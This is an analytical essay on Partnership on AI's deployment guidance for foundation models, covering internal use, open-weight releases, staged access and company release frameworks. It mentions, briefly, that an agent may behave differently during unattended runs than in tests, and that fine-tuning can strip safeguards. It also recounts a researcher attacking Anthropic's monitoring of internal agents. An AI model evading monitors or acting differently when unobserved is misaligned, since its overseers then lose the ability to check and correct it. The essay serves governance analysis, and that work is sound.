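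Guideline 9 covers what the company tells the public. Its main part is a "key ingredient list", which can include the computing power used in training, the number of parameters, the model's architecture and the approach to training data. Since the list only "can" include these, a company could publish a short one and still claim to meet the guideline. It may also withhold information that carries enough risk of harm. The company also reports the model's benchmark results, limitations and risks, and explains how it tested the model and where the tests had gaps.

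The other two guidelines concern use of the model. Under guideline 10, the company gives downstream developers documentation on suitable uses, limitations and safe development. Under guideline 11, it restricts unsafe uses by building safety features into the model and its interface, publishing terms of use, checking who its users are, limiting their requests and filtering content. It retests these controls regularly, including against jailbreaks. As a recommended practice, it also takes steps to ensure that users read and understand the terms.

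### After release

Under guideline 12, the company monitors the model's performance, fairness and misuse, and any risks from combining it with other models. The company decides in advance how to respond to problems, including whom to notify.

Guideline 13, on incident reporting, requires a secure channel for outsiders to report safety incidents and a way for the company's own teams to report them. The company must also notify regulators and partners of critical incidents "according to established criteria". Partnership on AI doesn't supply those criteria or set a deadline, and notes that practices in this area are still emerging.

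Later American state laws are more exact. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the deadline as 15 days under California's SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act as signed in December 2025. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a Partnership on AI study of 13 providers. The public now knows more than ever about how people use the models and how the models might affect the labour market, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

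Decommissioning (guideline 14) has three steps, and the company sets criteria for each:

- Restrict: limit the model to fewer uses.
- Suspend: stop all use for a time while engineers fix the problem.
- Retire: take the model out of service permanently.

If fraudsters started using the assistant to forge invoices, for example, the company could block financial documents. It could suspend the whole model if the fraud continued, and retire it if no fix worked. Agreeing on these criteria is easier before launch, when taking the model offline would not yet cost any revenue. Someone could still steal the stored weights after a model is retired, so providers are advised to keep checking retired models.

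The baseline for Guideline 15, "Develop transparency reporting standards", is only to take part in joint efforts to agree on such standards. Regular reports on usage and rule violations are recommended, but a company can meet the baseline without publishing them.

### Effects on society

Guideline 16 supports inspection by third parties, such as academics and civil society groups. It overlaps with external evaluation but also covers training data and aims at audits of specific real-world uses, such as an assistant that screens job applicants.

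Guideline 17 is meant to protect workers who label training data or check a model's answers. The company or its contractor should pay them more than the local living wage, give them clear instructions, let them opt out of tasks and provide a way to report problems. Paying above the living wage is one of the few practices in the Guidance that an outsider could check against a number.

Under guideline 18, the provider should assess the model's effects on human rights before release, with attention to vulnerable communities. It should give developers and users clear ways to send feedback (19), and it should measure and report energy use and carbon emissions (20). For realistic synthetic media (21), it should provide notices that viewers or listeners can perceive and hidden marks in the file, and evaluate how easily people could tamper with them.

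The last guideline, on severe labour-market risks, applies only to this combination. The company consults experts and affected communities and decides how severe the expected effects on jobs must be before it discloses them. It then assesses the likely effects, shares its findings and methods, and reviews the threshold as the technology changes.

Suppose the company expects its assistant to replace one in ten call-centre workers in a region within two years. If it has set its threshold for severe impact at one in five, it could argue that it has nothing severe to disclose. Consultation makes such a convenient threshold less likely, but the company still makes the final choice.

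### Counting the guidelines

The table gives the number of guidelines on the website for each combination.

| Capability tier | Closed | Research | Restricted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Advanced | 5 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Frontier | 8 | 13 | 22 | No list, only advice to start with restricted access |

Every list includes the same five guidelines: scanning for risks, security, risk management, internal evaluation and fair treatment of data workers. Specialised and closed models have only these five. Restricted frontier models have three more guidelines than restricted advanced models: responsible iteration, the pre-systems card and labour-market risk.

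The number of guidelines for the frontier and closed combination is uncertain. The website has eight headings, but it prints the text for the pre-systems card under the heading on security vulnerabilities and omits the security practices. If someone merged two guidelines by accident, the intended number was nine. The Partnership on AI's 2024 checklist for the same combination has eight, with the correct security text and no pre-systems card.

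That checklist also has an error, since its box for the release type describes restricted access. These errors are small, but the one on the website matters because a company relying on it would find no advice on protecting the weights of an unreleased frontier model, which thieves might want more than any other.

Combinations with the same number of guidelines can also differ in grade. Specialised and advanced closed models both have five guidelines, but scanning and security are only recommended for specialised models and are baseline for advanced ones.

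### Three guidelines across the grid

External evaluation, monitoring and safeguards are examples of practices that change from one list to another. In this table, "baseline" means the guideline includes at least one baseline practice.

| Combination | External evaluation | Monitoring | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised, open | None | Recommended | Baseline |
| Specialised, restricted | None | Recommended | Baseline |
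| Specialised, research | None | Recommended | Recommended |
| Advanced, open | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Advanced, restricted | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Advanced, research | None | Baseline | Recommended |
| Frontier, restricted | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Frontier, research | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Any tier, closed | None | None | None |

The guidelines set no intermediate level of external evaluation. They ask for none for a specialised model, but for both outside researchers and an independent audit for an advanced model on general release. Only the frontier tier asks that evaluators get enough access, computing power and time. Without that provision, a company can technically provide "controlled access" while giving researchers too little time or too slow a connection to evaluate the model properly.

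For research releases, external evaluation starts at the frontier tier, and the independent audit is only recommended. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a blog post from November 2024, explains that the treatment is lighter because a release that demonstrates a new technique doesn't need the same guardrails as one that could affect millions of people.

Monitoring is recommended for specialised models and baseline for advanced ones. The provider of a restricted specialised model should "consider lightweight ongoing monitoring", while the provider of an advanced model should establish monitoring procedures. With open weights, monitoring can mean little more than reading public comments on sites such as GitHub, because the provider can't see how people use the copies they download.

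Safeguards change most between specialised and advanced models under restricted release. Identity checks appear for the first time, and retesting controls against jailbreaks moves from recommended to baseline. The baseline safeguards are the same for advanced and frontier models, so a voice cloner has the same minimum as the strongest agent on the market. The difficulty of telling an advanced model from a frontier one therefore matters less for safeguards.

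### Whether demands grow with capability and availability

According to Partnership on AI, the guidelines are more extensive for more capable models and for more available release types. The counts support the claim about capability, since within each release type that has a list for every tier, the number of guidelines never falls from one capability tier to the next. Where the number stays the same, as with closed models, the practices become stricter.

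Some practices don't follow this pattern. Under restricted release, third-party inspection is baseline for specialised models, only recommended for advanced models, and baseline again for frontier models. A music generator therefore has a stricter minimum for inspection than a general-purpose chatbot. The Guidance doesn't explain this, and I suspect it is an oversight.

The same may be true of research releases. The baseline for an advanced model includes two measures that the baseline for a frontier model does not: comprehensive cybersecurity standards from the start of development, and red teaming to test whether people could get around the safety features after release.

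Another exception, on public reporting, is probably deliberate. Only frontier providers may leave items off the key ingredient list because publishing them would be too risky. Providers of advanced models should also disclose their architecture and training methods in their general reporting, but the matching practice for frontier models omits both. Details of a very capable model may well help someone misuse or copy it. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep such details secret, and they judge the risk themselves, so the public may learn least about frontier models even though they matter most.

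In every tier, the list of guidelines grows from closed to research to restricted release, as more people outside the company get to use the model. It doesn't grow further under open release, when the provider publishes the weights. Specialised models have 10 guidelines under open release and 11 under restricted release. Advanced models have 19 under both, with 47 baseline practices for open models and 48 for restricted ones.

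The list of safeguards is shorter for open models because an open release removes some of the provider's controls, not because the risk is lower. A provider can't verify users or limit requests when the model runs on somebody else's computer. Openness also adds one practice to the advanced baseline, which is to test before release whether further training could undo the safety features.

### Models that stay inside the company

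Closed models have the shortest lists. In the Partnership on AI checklist of 2024, a closed frontier model has 26 baseline practices, compared with 63 for a restricted one. The closed-model list includes red teaming by outside experts but has no guideline on safeguards, monitoring, incident reporting or decommissioning. Two of its practices refer to guidance "below" on public reporting, but none follows. The drafters seem to have shortened the restricted list without adapting everything they kept.

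The short list was easier to defend in 2023, when the website described closed development as a stage before any possible public release. A model at that stage had no customers, so there was little misuse to monitor and no public to warn.

By 2024, Partnership on AI instead intended the checklist for companies that build a model directly into their products without releasing it, a practice it expected to become more common. It compared these models to recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in a feed. Nobody outside the company can query such a system, yet it can affect millions of people, so the short checklist doesn't suit this use.

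It doesn't suit the work models do for their own developers either. Kwon and Casper describe several ways an internal model can be riskier than the version on sale. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's code, change experimental software and start training runs. Employees may also be able to rewrite its instructions, and one could direct it towards harm on purpose or by accident.

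Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

Several of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, began in testing or internal use and involved no outside customers. The list for closed frontier models includes no advice on monitoring for such incidents or on whom to notify afterwards.

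The list arguably covers part of this through scanning for risks, responsible iteration and red teaming, and a careful company might well treat monitoring as part of that work. But these are mostly ways of testing a model, and an agent that behaves well in tests may behave differently during a long overnight run of routine work with access to the company's servers. None of these practices gives the company a reason to tell a regulator when that happens.

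The law now goes further than the voluntary guidance on internal deployment. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) reported that some experts saw internal deployment as a potential legal loophole. Maheshwari and colleagues find that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code have all since come to require plans for managing the risks of internal use, and reports on those risks.

The loophole is smaller but still there. According to Kwon and Casper, the two state laws leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined and provide no independent check on what companies report. The EU Code requires incident reporting throughout a model's life, but it requires a detailed model report only when the model goes on the market. Until then, regulators rely mainly on the company's general safety framework.

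Company policies vary too. In *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, OpenAI wrote that models at its Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them, and that it had no such model at the time. Astra reached that level within a year. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterwards.

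Researchers have worked out much of what a better list for closed models could contain. In the full version of the report on internal use, Delaney and Maheshwari (2026) distinguish misbehaviour by the AI from threats by insiders, and examine the means, motive and opportunity for each. They want a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

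In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose specific questions, such as how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, who has access, and which uses the company prohibits. They count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work for its developer, even if customers can use it too. This definition avoids a problem with the Guidance, under which a provider picks one release type and may overlook what the same model does in-house.

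The main objection to such disclosure is that it could reveal business secrets, or help an attacker or a misaligned model get around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. In support, they cite the case of David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

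Partnership on AI could close much of the gap by adapting its existing guidelines. The monitoring guideline for restricted models would need some rewriting to cover a company's own agents. The incident-reporting guideline would need very little, since its baseline already includes a way for internal teams to report incidents and a duty to notify regulators of critical ones.

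## Releasing model weights openly

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can restrict, retrain or switch off only its own copy. Much of the advice for other kinds of release relies on the provider staying in control of the model, so drafters have to treat open release as a special case.

### What the provider gives up

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can't take back the copies that others have downloaded. Partnership on AI suggests that providers decide in advance when to stop hosting the weights, when to change the licence to limit or forbid further use, and when to end support. These steps may discourage new users.

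The provider can't monitor how people use their copies of the model. Many open models run on fairly cheap hardware, and the provider might hear about misuse only from victims or journalists.

The third thing lost in an open release is safeguards. Filters that run on the provider's servers don't come with the weights. The model's trained refusals of dangerous requests do, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, as researchers did cheaply with Llama 2. Fine-tuning can also make a model safer, depending on who does it and why.

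Closed models have similar weaknesses, since users can trick them with prompts and some providers sell fine-tuning. But the provider of a closed model can respond after it discovers the problem. An open release gives up this ability while bringing more competition and letting outsiders study the model, including for safety research.

Open models usually come with restrictions. According to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the licences of leading models often set conditions on users' age, location or the size of their user base. Meta's Llama 3 counts as open, but OLMo, from the research institute AI2, is more open because AI2 shares more components and imposes fewer restrictions.

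### What the Guidance asks of open models

A checklist of 15 mitigations for advanced models with open weights has accompanied the website's list of 19 guidelines since 2024. The checklist does not grade mitigations as baseline or recommended. Its wording is often mild: providers "should" filter their training data, but they "can" run safety evaluations and "could" stage their releases.

Testing before release matters most because providers can do little once the weights are public. Partnership on AI reports a suggestion that providers should therefore hold open models to a higher standard than proprietary ones. Testers can imitate an attacker by fine-tuning the model to behave as badly as possible, then measuring what it will do. Providers can also train the model to resist such changes. Research on "self-destructing" models, which stop working when someone tries to remove their safeguards,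 is at an early stage.

Watermarks and similar hidden marks show promise for images, audio and video, but no robust method exists for text from either open or closed models. A company that runs its own language model can add a watermark as the model generates text, but anyone with the weights can skip that step.

A provider can also release a model under a responsible AI licence that forbids harmful uses. Usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce such a licence, and enforcement costs money. Partnership on AI adds that these licences conflict with open-source norms, which don't restrict how people use software, and might drive users towards less restricted models. A careful provider could then lose users to a careless one, leaving less money for the safer model.

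None of the three 2024 checklists covers frontier models with open weights. The only advice for their providers is to begin with staged release and restricted access. Partnership on AI expects that open release may become viable as norms mature, if providers demonstrate adequate safeguards.

It doesn't specify what would count as adequate. In its paper on the value chain, Partnership on AI acknowledged that nobody had yet set out the risk thresholds that would weigh against open release, though governments and companies had made shared thresholds a priority at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. A provider therefore has a starting point but no test for deciding when to release the weights openly.

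### Staging the release of weights

A staged release might begin with a few trusted partners, continue with a wider group of researchers and developers, and end with the public. At each stage the provider looks for new harms before it widens access. Weights can leak from even a small group, so the early stages need good security too.

The restricted stages test a model under different conditions from open release. While users reach the model through an API, filters are on and the provider can ban people. Six months without incident under those conditions are good evidence about the hosted service, but weaker evidence about a model that strangers can retrain in private. To learn how the model could be misused after retraining, the provider has to run an attacker's experiments itself, or let trusted partners fine-tune the model, before it publishes the weights.

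Providers can also stage a release by component, sharing the architecture, training data or safety-testing tools while holding back the weights. Partnership on AI gives the example of researchers who use the architecture and training data to look for bias. Partial release preserves some of the scientific value of openness, but a small company that wants to build on the model gains little without the weights.

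### The organisations after the provider

If the provider loses control, some of the responsibility has to fall on others. Commenters on the first version of the Guidance had asked about these others, and on 11 April 2024 Partnership on AI and GitHub, a platform where developers share code, held a workshop with people from industry, academia and civil society. The workshop produced a map of the open-model value chain, meaning everyone involved in building a model, turning it into products and getting those products to users. The main actors, from the provider onwards, are as follows.

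| Actor | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains the model and distributes the weights | Meta (Llama 3), AI2 (OLMo) |
| Model adapter | Fine-tunes the model, or makes it run on other hardware | The makers of Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama, and Meditron, a medical one |
| Hosting service | Offers models for download, runs them for users, or both | GitHub, Civitai, Hugging Face |
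| Application developer | Builds the model into a product | Midjourney, Meta AI's web interface |
| Distribution platform | Carries the products and what people make with them | Facebook, YouTube, Apple's App Store |

The full map also includes chip makers and cloud companies, suppliers of data, organisations that evaluate models, and users.

The table simplifies the order. A model may go through several rounds of fine-tuning or none, and one company may fill several roles. An actor's ability to address misuse also depends more on whether the model runs on its machines than on its title. A hosting service that runs models for its users can monitor them much as an application developer can, but one that only offers downloads has almost as little information about misuse as the provider.

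With a closed model, one company often fills most of these roles. That makes it easier to decide who is responsible, but it also concentrates control and lets outsiders see less. When more organisations divide the roles among themselves, each can more easily assume that another has dealt with a problem.

### Fifteen mitigations

Of the workshop's 15 mitigations, ten aim to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Each has one or more primary actors, and seven also have secondary actors who should consider, adapt or support the measure. The table follows the workshop paper's assignments.

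| Mitigation | Primary actors | Secondary actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevent** | | |
| Source and filter training data responsibly | Providers | Adapters |
| Evaluate safety and misuse, inside and outside the company | Providers | Adapters, application developers |
| Disclose that content is AI-generated | Providers, application developers | None |
| Give guidance and tools to downstream developers | Providers | Adapters |
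| Publish a responsible AI licence | Providers | None |
| Moderate hosted models | Hosting services | None |
| Add safety measures for the specific use | Adapters, application developers | None |
| Stage the release | Providers | None |
| Build durable safeguards into the model | Providers | Adapters |
| Release models with digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Providers | None |
| **Detect** | | |
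| Monitor misuse, unintended uses and feedback | Providers, application developers | Adapters, hosting services |
| Set up incident reporting channels | Providers, hosting services, application developers | Adapters |
| **Respond** | | |
| Enforce consequences for breaking the rules | Hosting services, application developers | None |
| Plan for decommissioning and incidents | Providers, hosting services | Adapters |
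| Develop and follow transparency reporting standards | Providers, hosting services, application developers | None |

Providers are primary actors for 12 of the 15 measures, including eight of the ten preventive ones. Although the workshop set out to spread responsibility along the chain, most of it stays with providers. That makes sense for measures such as filtering the training data, which adapters can't redo for a model they didn't train.

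The small role given to adapters is harder to justify. They are a primary actor for only one mitigation, safety measures for the specific use, and a secondary actor for seven. Yet an adapter can remove the provider's safeguards, deliberately or while training the model for something else. For instance, a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to give blunt medical answers might weaken its refusals without noticing. Adapters could catch such changes by repeating the provider's safety tests after fine-tuning, but they are only secondary actors for evaluation. Partnership on AI does expect that the adapter layer may deserve closer attention from policymakers as it matures.

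The way monitoring is assigned is also odd. According to the text, services that host models online should monitor use directly, because they can see it. Yet the workshop paper makes them secondary actors, and the later checklist from Partnership on AI does not list them for that item. A hosting service that checks only the list of actors could miss a task it can do better than the provider.

Hosting services have more to do before and after an incident, such as reviewing a model's documentation, responding to reports of abuse and taking models down. Some could review documentation before they accept an upload. The workshop paper notes the objections that such reviews suit software badly because developers change it constantly, and that they might make the hosting service a publisher instead of a neutral platform. GitHub, itself a hosting service, co-hosted the workshop and so had an interest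 in the question, but the worry about constant changes is reasonable.

Many of the measures work best on people who mean well. Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use, by people who are misguided or uninformed, from misuse, by people who intend harm. Good documentation can prevent a clinic from deploying a model that nobody tested on medical questions, but it won't stop a fraudster and may even help one. For misuse, the paper points to public safety measures outside the model, such as security protocols in biological laboratories.

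### Intimate images along the chain

Non-consensual intimate imagery shows how the parts work together. The term covers sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. Suppose a man wants fake nude pictures of a colleague and has access to an image generator with open weights.

The provider can act first by screening sexual material out of the training data, which should make the model worse at producing it. It should also look for child sexual abuse material, remove it and report it, and keep ordinary pictures of children apart from adult sexual content so that the model is less able to combine them. But someone who adapts the model can later fine-tune it on the missing material.

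The provider and the adapter can also add filters that block sexual output. These help inside a finished product, but if the man runs the model on his own computer, he can leave out a separate filter.

Someone who wants to misuse a model may not have the skill or patience to fine-tune one, so he looks for one that somebody else has adapted for the purpose. The hosting service can remove that model, make it harder to find through search, or suspend the person who uploaded it. Since enforcement relies on user accounts, it reaches people who upload models better than people who download them, and copies already downloaded remain in circulation.

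If he uses an app instead, an honest developer can detect attempts to make such images and let users report them. But some apps might be made specifically to undress people in photographs, and an app store would have to remove those. Once he posts the pictures, only the social media platform can limit their spread, and by then the colleague has already suffered harm.

In this example the hosting service probably has the best opportunity to intervene, because it can separate people who want a ready-made tool from the few who can build one. It can't stop a skilled and determined person. The levers also don't always apply in this order. Someone might use a general-purpose model without an adapter, or send the pictures privately without using a platform. Partnership on AI says more generally that the available levers depend on the incident.

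### Judging a release by what it adds

Whether all this is enough depends partly on what people could do without the model. Supporters of open release often argue that what matters is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a criminal can already write convincing phishing emails by hand, or with an older model, a new open model may change little. The same defences may also work, since a spam filter can block an email whether a person or a model wrote it.

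Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this argument into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first identifies a threat, along with the risk that already exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, and asks how easily society could defend against it, stating the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

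The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, took a similar approach in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It compared open weights with closed models and other existing technology, and concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights at that time nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

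The NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, which leaves the burden of proof on those who fear harm. Partnership on AI puts that burden on frontier providers by advising them not to publish weights yet. These positions are compatible, because a company can reasonably hold itself to a stricter standard than the law requires.

Partnership on AI also accepts much of the marginal-risk argument. It says it is crucial to weigh the net effect of an open release, including any improvement in defences against misuse. It thinks building an application on an open model probably doesn't add to the risk of toxicity, bias or misuse in that application. This is plausible when a developer adds its own safety features, but it leaves open how risky the model is when someone runs it without them.

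Critics of the approach reply that small increases in risk accumulate. If each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the previous one, the chance is 63% higher after ten releases, yet each provider can honestly describe its own contribution as small. The comparison misses the total increase because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

The critics are right that risks can accumulate, but so can defences, and withholding a model that is no better than those already available prevents very little harm. A sensible compromise is to compare a release with both the best existing open model and what was available on a fixed date in the past. Under the Guidance, providers already compare updates with a fixed starting point, the initial release.

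When a provider uses a closed model as the baseline for judging the risk its open model adds, the fair comparison is with what an attacker can get out of the closed model, allowing for its safeguards and their failures. If those safeguards block most dangerous requests, the open model could give people abilities they don't yet have, even if the closed model is equally capable.

### How long "not yet" lasts

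A frontier provider that withholds its weights delays the spread of its model's abilities only until someone else publishes the weights of a comparable model. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its index of general capability to estimate an average lag of about three months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated four to eight months. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and the lag in a specific dangerous skill may differ from the lag on general tests.

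If a company finishes a frontier model in January and follows the advice to begin with restricted access, these estimates would put comparable open weights between April and September. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in stages. At that pace, the company would finish its release after a rival's open weights had already made the caution moot.

Delaying open release by a few months can still be valuable if people use the time. Software companies with vetted access to the closed model, for example, can find and fix security flaws before attackers get a similar tool for free. A delay helps much less where defences take years to build, as when hospitals have to replace old equipment. Advice to delay release is therefore more useful with a list of what has to happen in the meantime, and the Guidance doesn't provide one for society at large.

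The lag also affects which models the advice to wait covers. An open model that trails the leaders by four months could still be the most dangerous one that anybody can download. But it is not well beyond the state of the art, so the comparative questions place it in the advanced tier, where there is no advice to wait. The question about acting in the real world might bring it under that advice, but that question concerns tools the provider enables, and a provider that publishes only weights could answer "no".

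### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight models, published a summary of its rules for systemic risk on its website. The rules address this gap. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four risks they cover: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

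DeepSeek gives an unreleased model a level in each area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the frontier models that companies offer through controlled channels.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the risk against red lines, apply mitigations and get approval from the ethics committee |
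| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, document it internally and get the committee's approval |

A model can therefore rank low overall and still face the stricter rules because of one skill. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model through the website or API doesn't automatically allow DeepSeek to publish the weights. DeepSeek has not announced that it will keep any particular model closed, and it remains committed to open weights, according to Yicai Global.

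DeepSeek must also test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This avoids judging downloadable weights by how a filtered chatbot behaves. The test is still milder than the one Partnership on AI describes, in which testers retrain the model to do harm. *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that DeepSeek should also consider a staged release at L2.

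L2 is the most useful part of the scheme because it covers models that lead the open field but trail closed models, which the Guidance's advice to frontier providers can miss. DeepSeek also combines the two sides of the dispute over marginal risk. The comparison with other models determines how much scrutiny a release gets, while the red lines are meant to limit the total risk.

The combination leaves a gap at L1, where a model slightly weaker than the best open one needs no red-line analysis, even if the best open one came from a less careful company and was too dangerous to publish. Like the Guidance's frontier tier, the levels also shift as other models improve, so DeepSeek could wait until a model drops from L3 to L2 and then publish it without showing the safety margin that L3 requires.

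Much depends on how DeepSeek sets the red lines and measures the distance from them. The Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that the company acknowledges basing the lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. DeepSeek keeps the record of the safety margin internal, so outsiders can't tell how wide the margin is. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams that include management, security, legal and product. It may invite outside experts when necessary, but doesn't have to.

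Even so, the policy is a large step for a Chinese open-weight developer. The same Bulgarian article cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent have already released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Removing a dangerous capability lets a company release most of what makes a model useful, provided that users can't cheaply train the capability back in. The company can test this before release by trying to retrain it.

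## What is left to the individual release decision

In guideline 5, Partnership on AI asks every provider to set up review processes and decide, among other things, "when a model should not be released", but it doesn't suggest an answer. DeepSeek has at least written down its conditions for publishing a model's weights.

Partnership on AI's wording barely changes across its grid of model and release types. For a specialised model with open weights, it gives enterprise risk management and ethics review as examples of oversight processes. For a frontier model under restricted release, it adds independent safety boards. The developer of a very dangerous model therefore gets slightly more advice than the maker of a music generator about who should consider the release decision, but no more help in making it.

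The guidelines on testing also leave the release decision to the provider. After each round of tests, the provider should address the risks it found and adapt its release plans "accordingly". Suppose a red team gets a new model to help plan a cyberattack in three attempts out of a hundred. The provider could retrain the model, offer it only to vetted customers, or decide that this rate is low enough and launch on schedule. The first two options clearly follow the guidelines, and the provider could probably defend the third as well.

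Anyone deciding on a release therefore has to answer several questions without help from the Guidance:

- How much remaining risk is acceptable?
- How much evidence is enough?
- Who makes the final decision?
- Who gets access first?
- How long does each stage last, and what has to happen before the next one?
- Do competitors' releases count?

In 2023 there was little evidence on which to base firm answers. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) found that experts still lacked data on the risks and benefits of different kinds of access, so much of the research relied on theory. They nevertheless wanted companies to publish their criteria for widening access, withdrawing it and not releasing a model at all.

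### Acceptable risk and sufficient evidence

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company may release a model rated High only when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. For a model rated Critical, the safeguards must also meet that test during development.

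This specifies the size of the harm but not its acceptable probability. A one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster on that scale could both count as sufficiently minimised.

OpenAI's staff present the evidence in two reports. The Capabilities Report contains test results, which they compare with scores chosen in advance as warning signs. The Safeguards Report describes the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. OpenAI also sets a pass mark for each safeguard.

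The framework gives examples of what OpenAI might measure, such as the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but it sets no thresholds for passing. The critical analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

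Under the safety and security chapter of the EU Code, providers also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and explains how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin for uncertainty. It may continue with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

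A provider could still set a lenient threshold. But it has to justify that threshold in a document that the European Commission's AI Office can read, so it can't quietly change the threshold when a promising model exceeds it.

The law can also widen the range of risks that a company considers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's SB 53. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

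### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards and different conditions for the release. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

The company's leadership chooses the group's members for one-year terms and can also decide without consulting them. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

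This arrangement makes one person responsible, which is useful if something goes wrong. But the leaders appoint their own advisers, and they also want to sell the product. The board can act as a check only if it learns of a problem in time. The framework allows the advisory group to consult independent experts but doesn't require it to.

Outsiders can't always tell who does the work behind the reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained.

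### Whether competitors' releases count

Under OpenAI's framework, competitors' releases can affect its release decisions in two ways. When the advisory group judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, it considers how much risk other companies' models already create. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards.

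Under the second option, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but how far it can relax its standards still depends on what the least careful company does. The public announcement may be the most useful condition, because a company would have to admit that it was relaxing its standards and explain why.

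Anthropic made a larger concession to competition in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and that, without a significant lead over a competitor, it would no longer pause.

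A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the world gets the dangerous model anyway, and the careful company has less influence over what happens next. The same problem limited what OpenAI could achieve by delaying GPT-2.

But every company can use this argument at once. The leading companies are often only months apart, so few would ever be far enough ahead to be required to pause. The exception weakens the pledge most when competition is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to skip a test.

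### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to a Critical model for the first time. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

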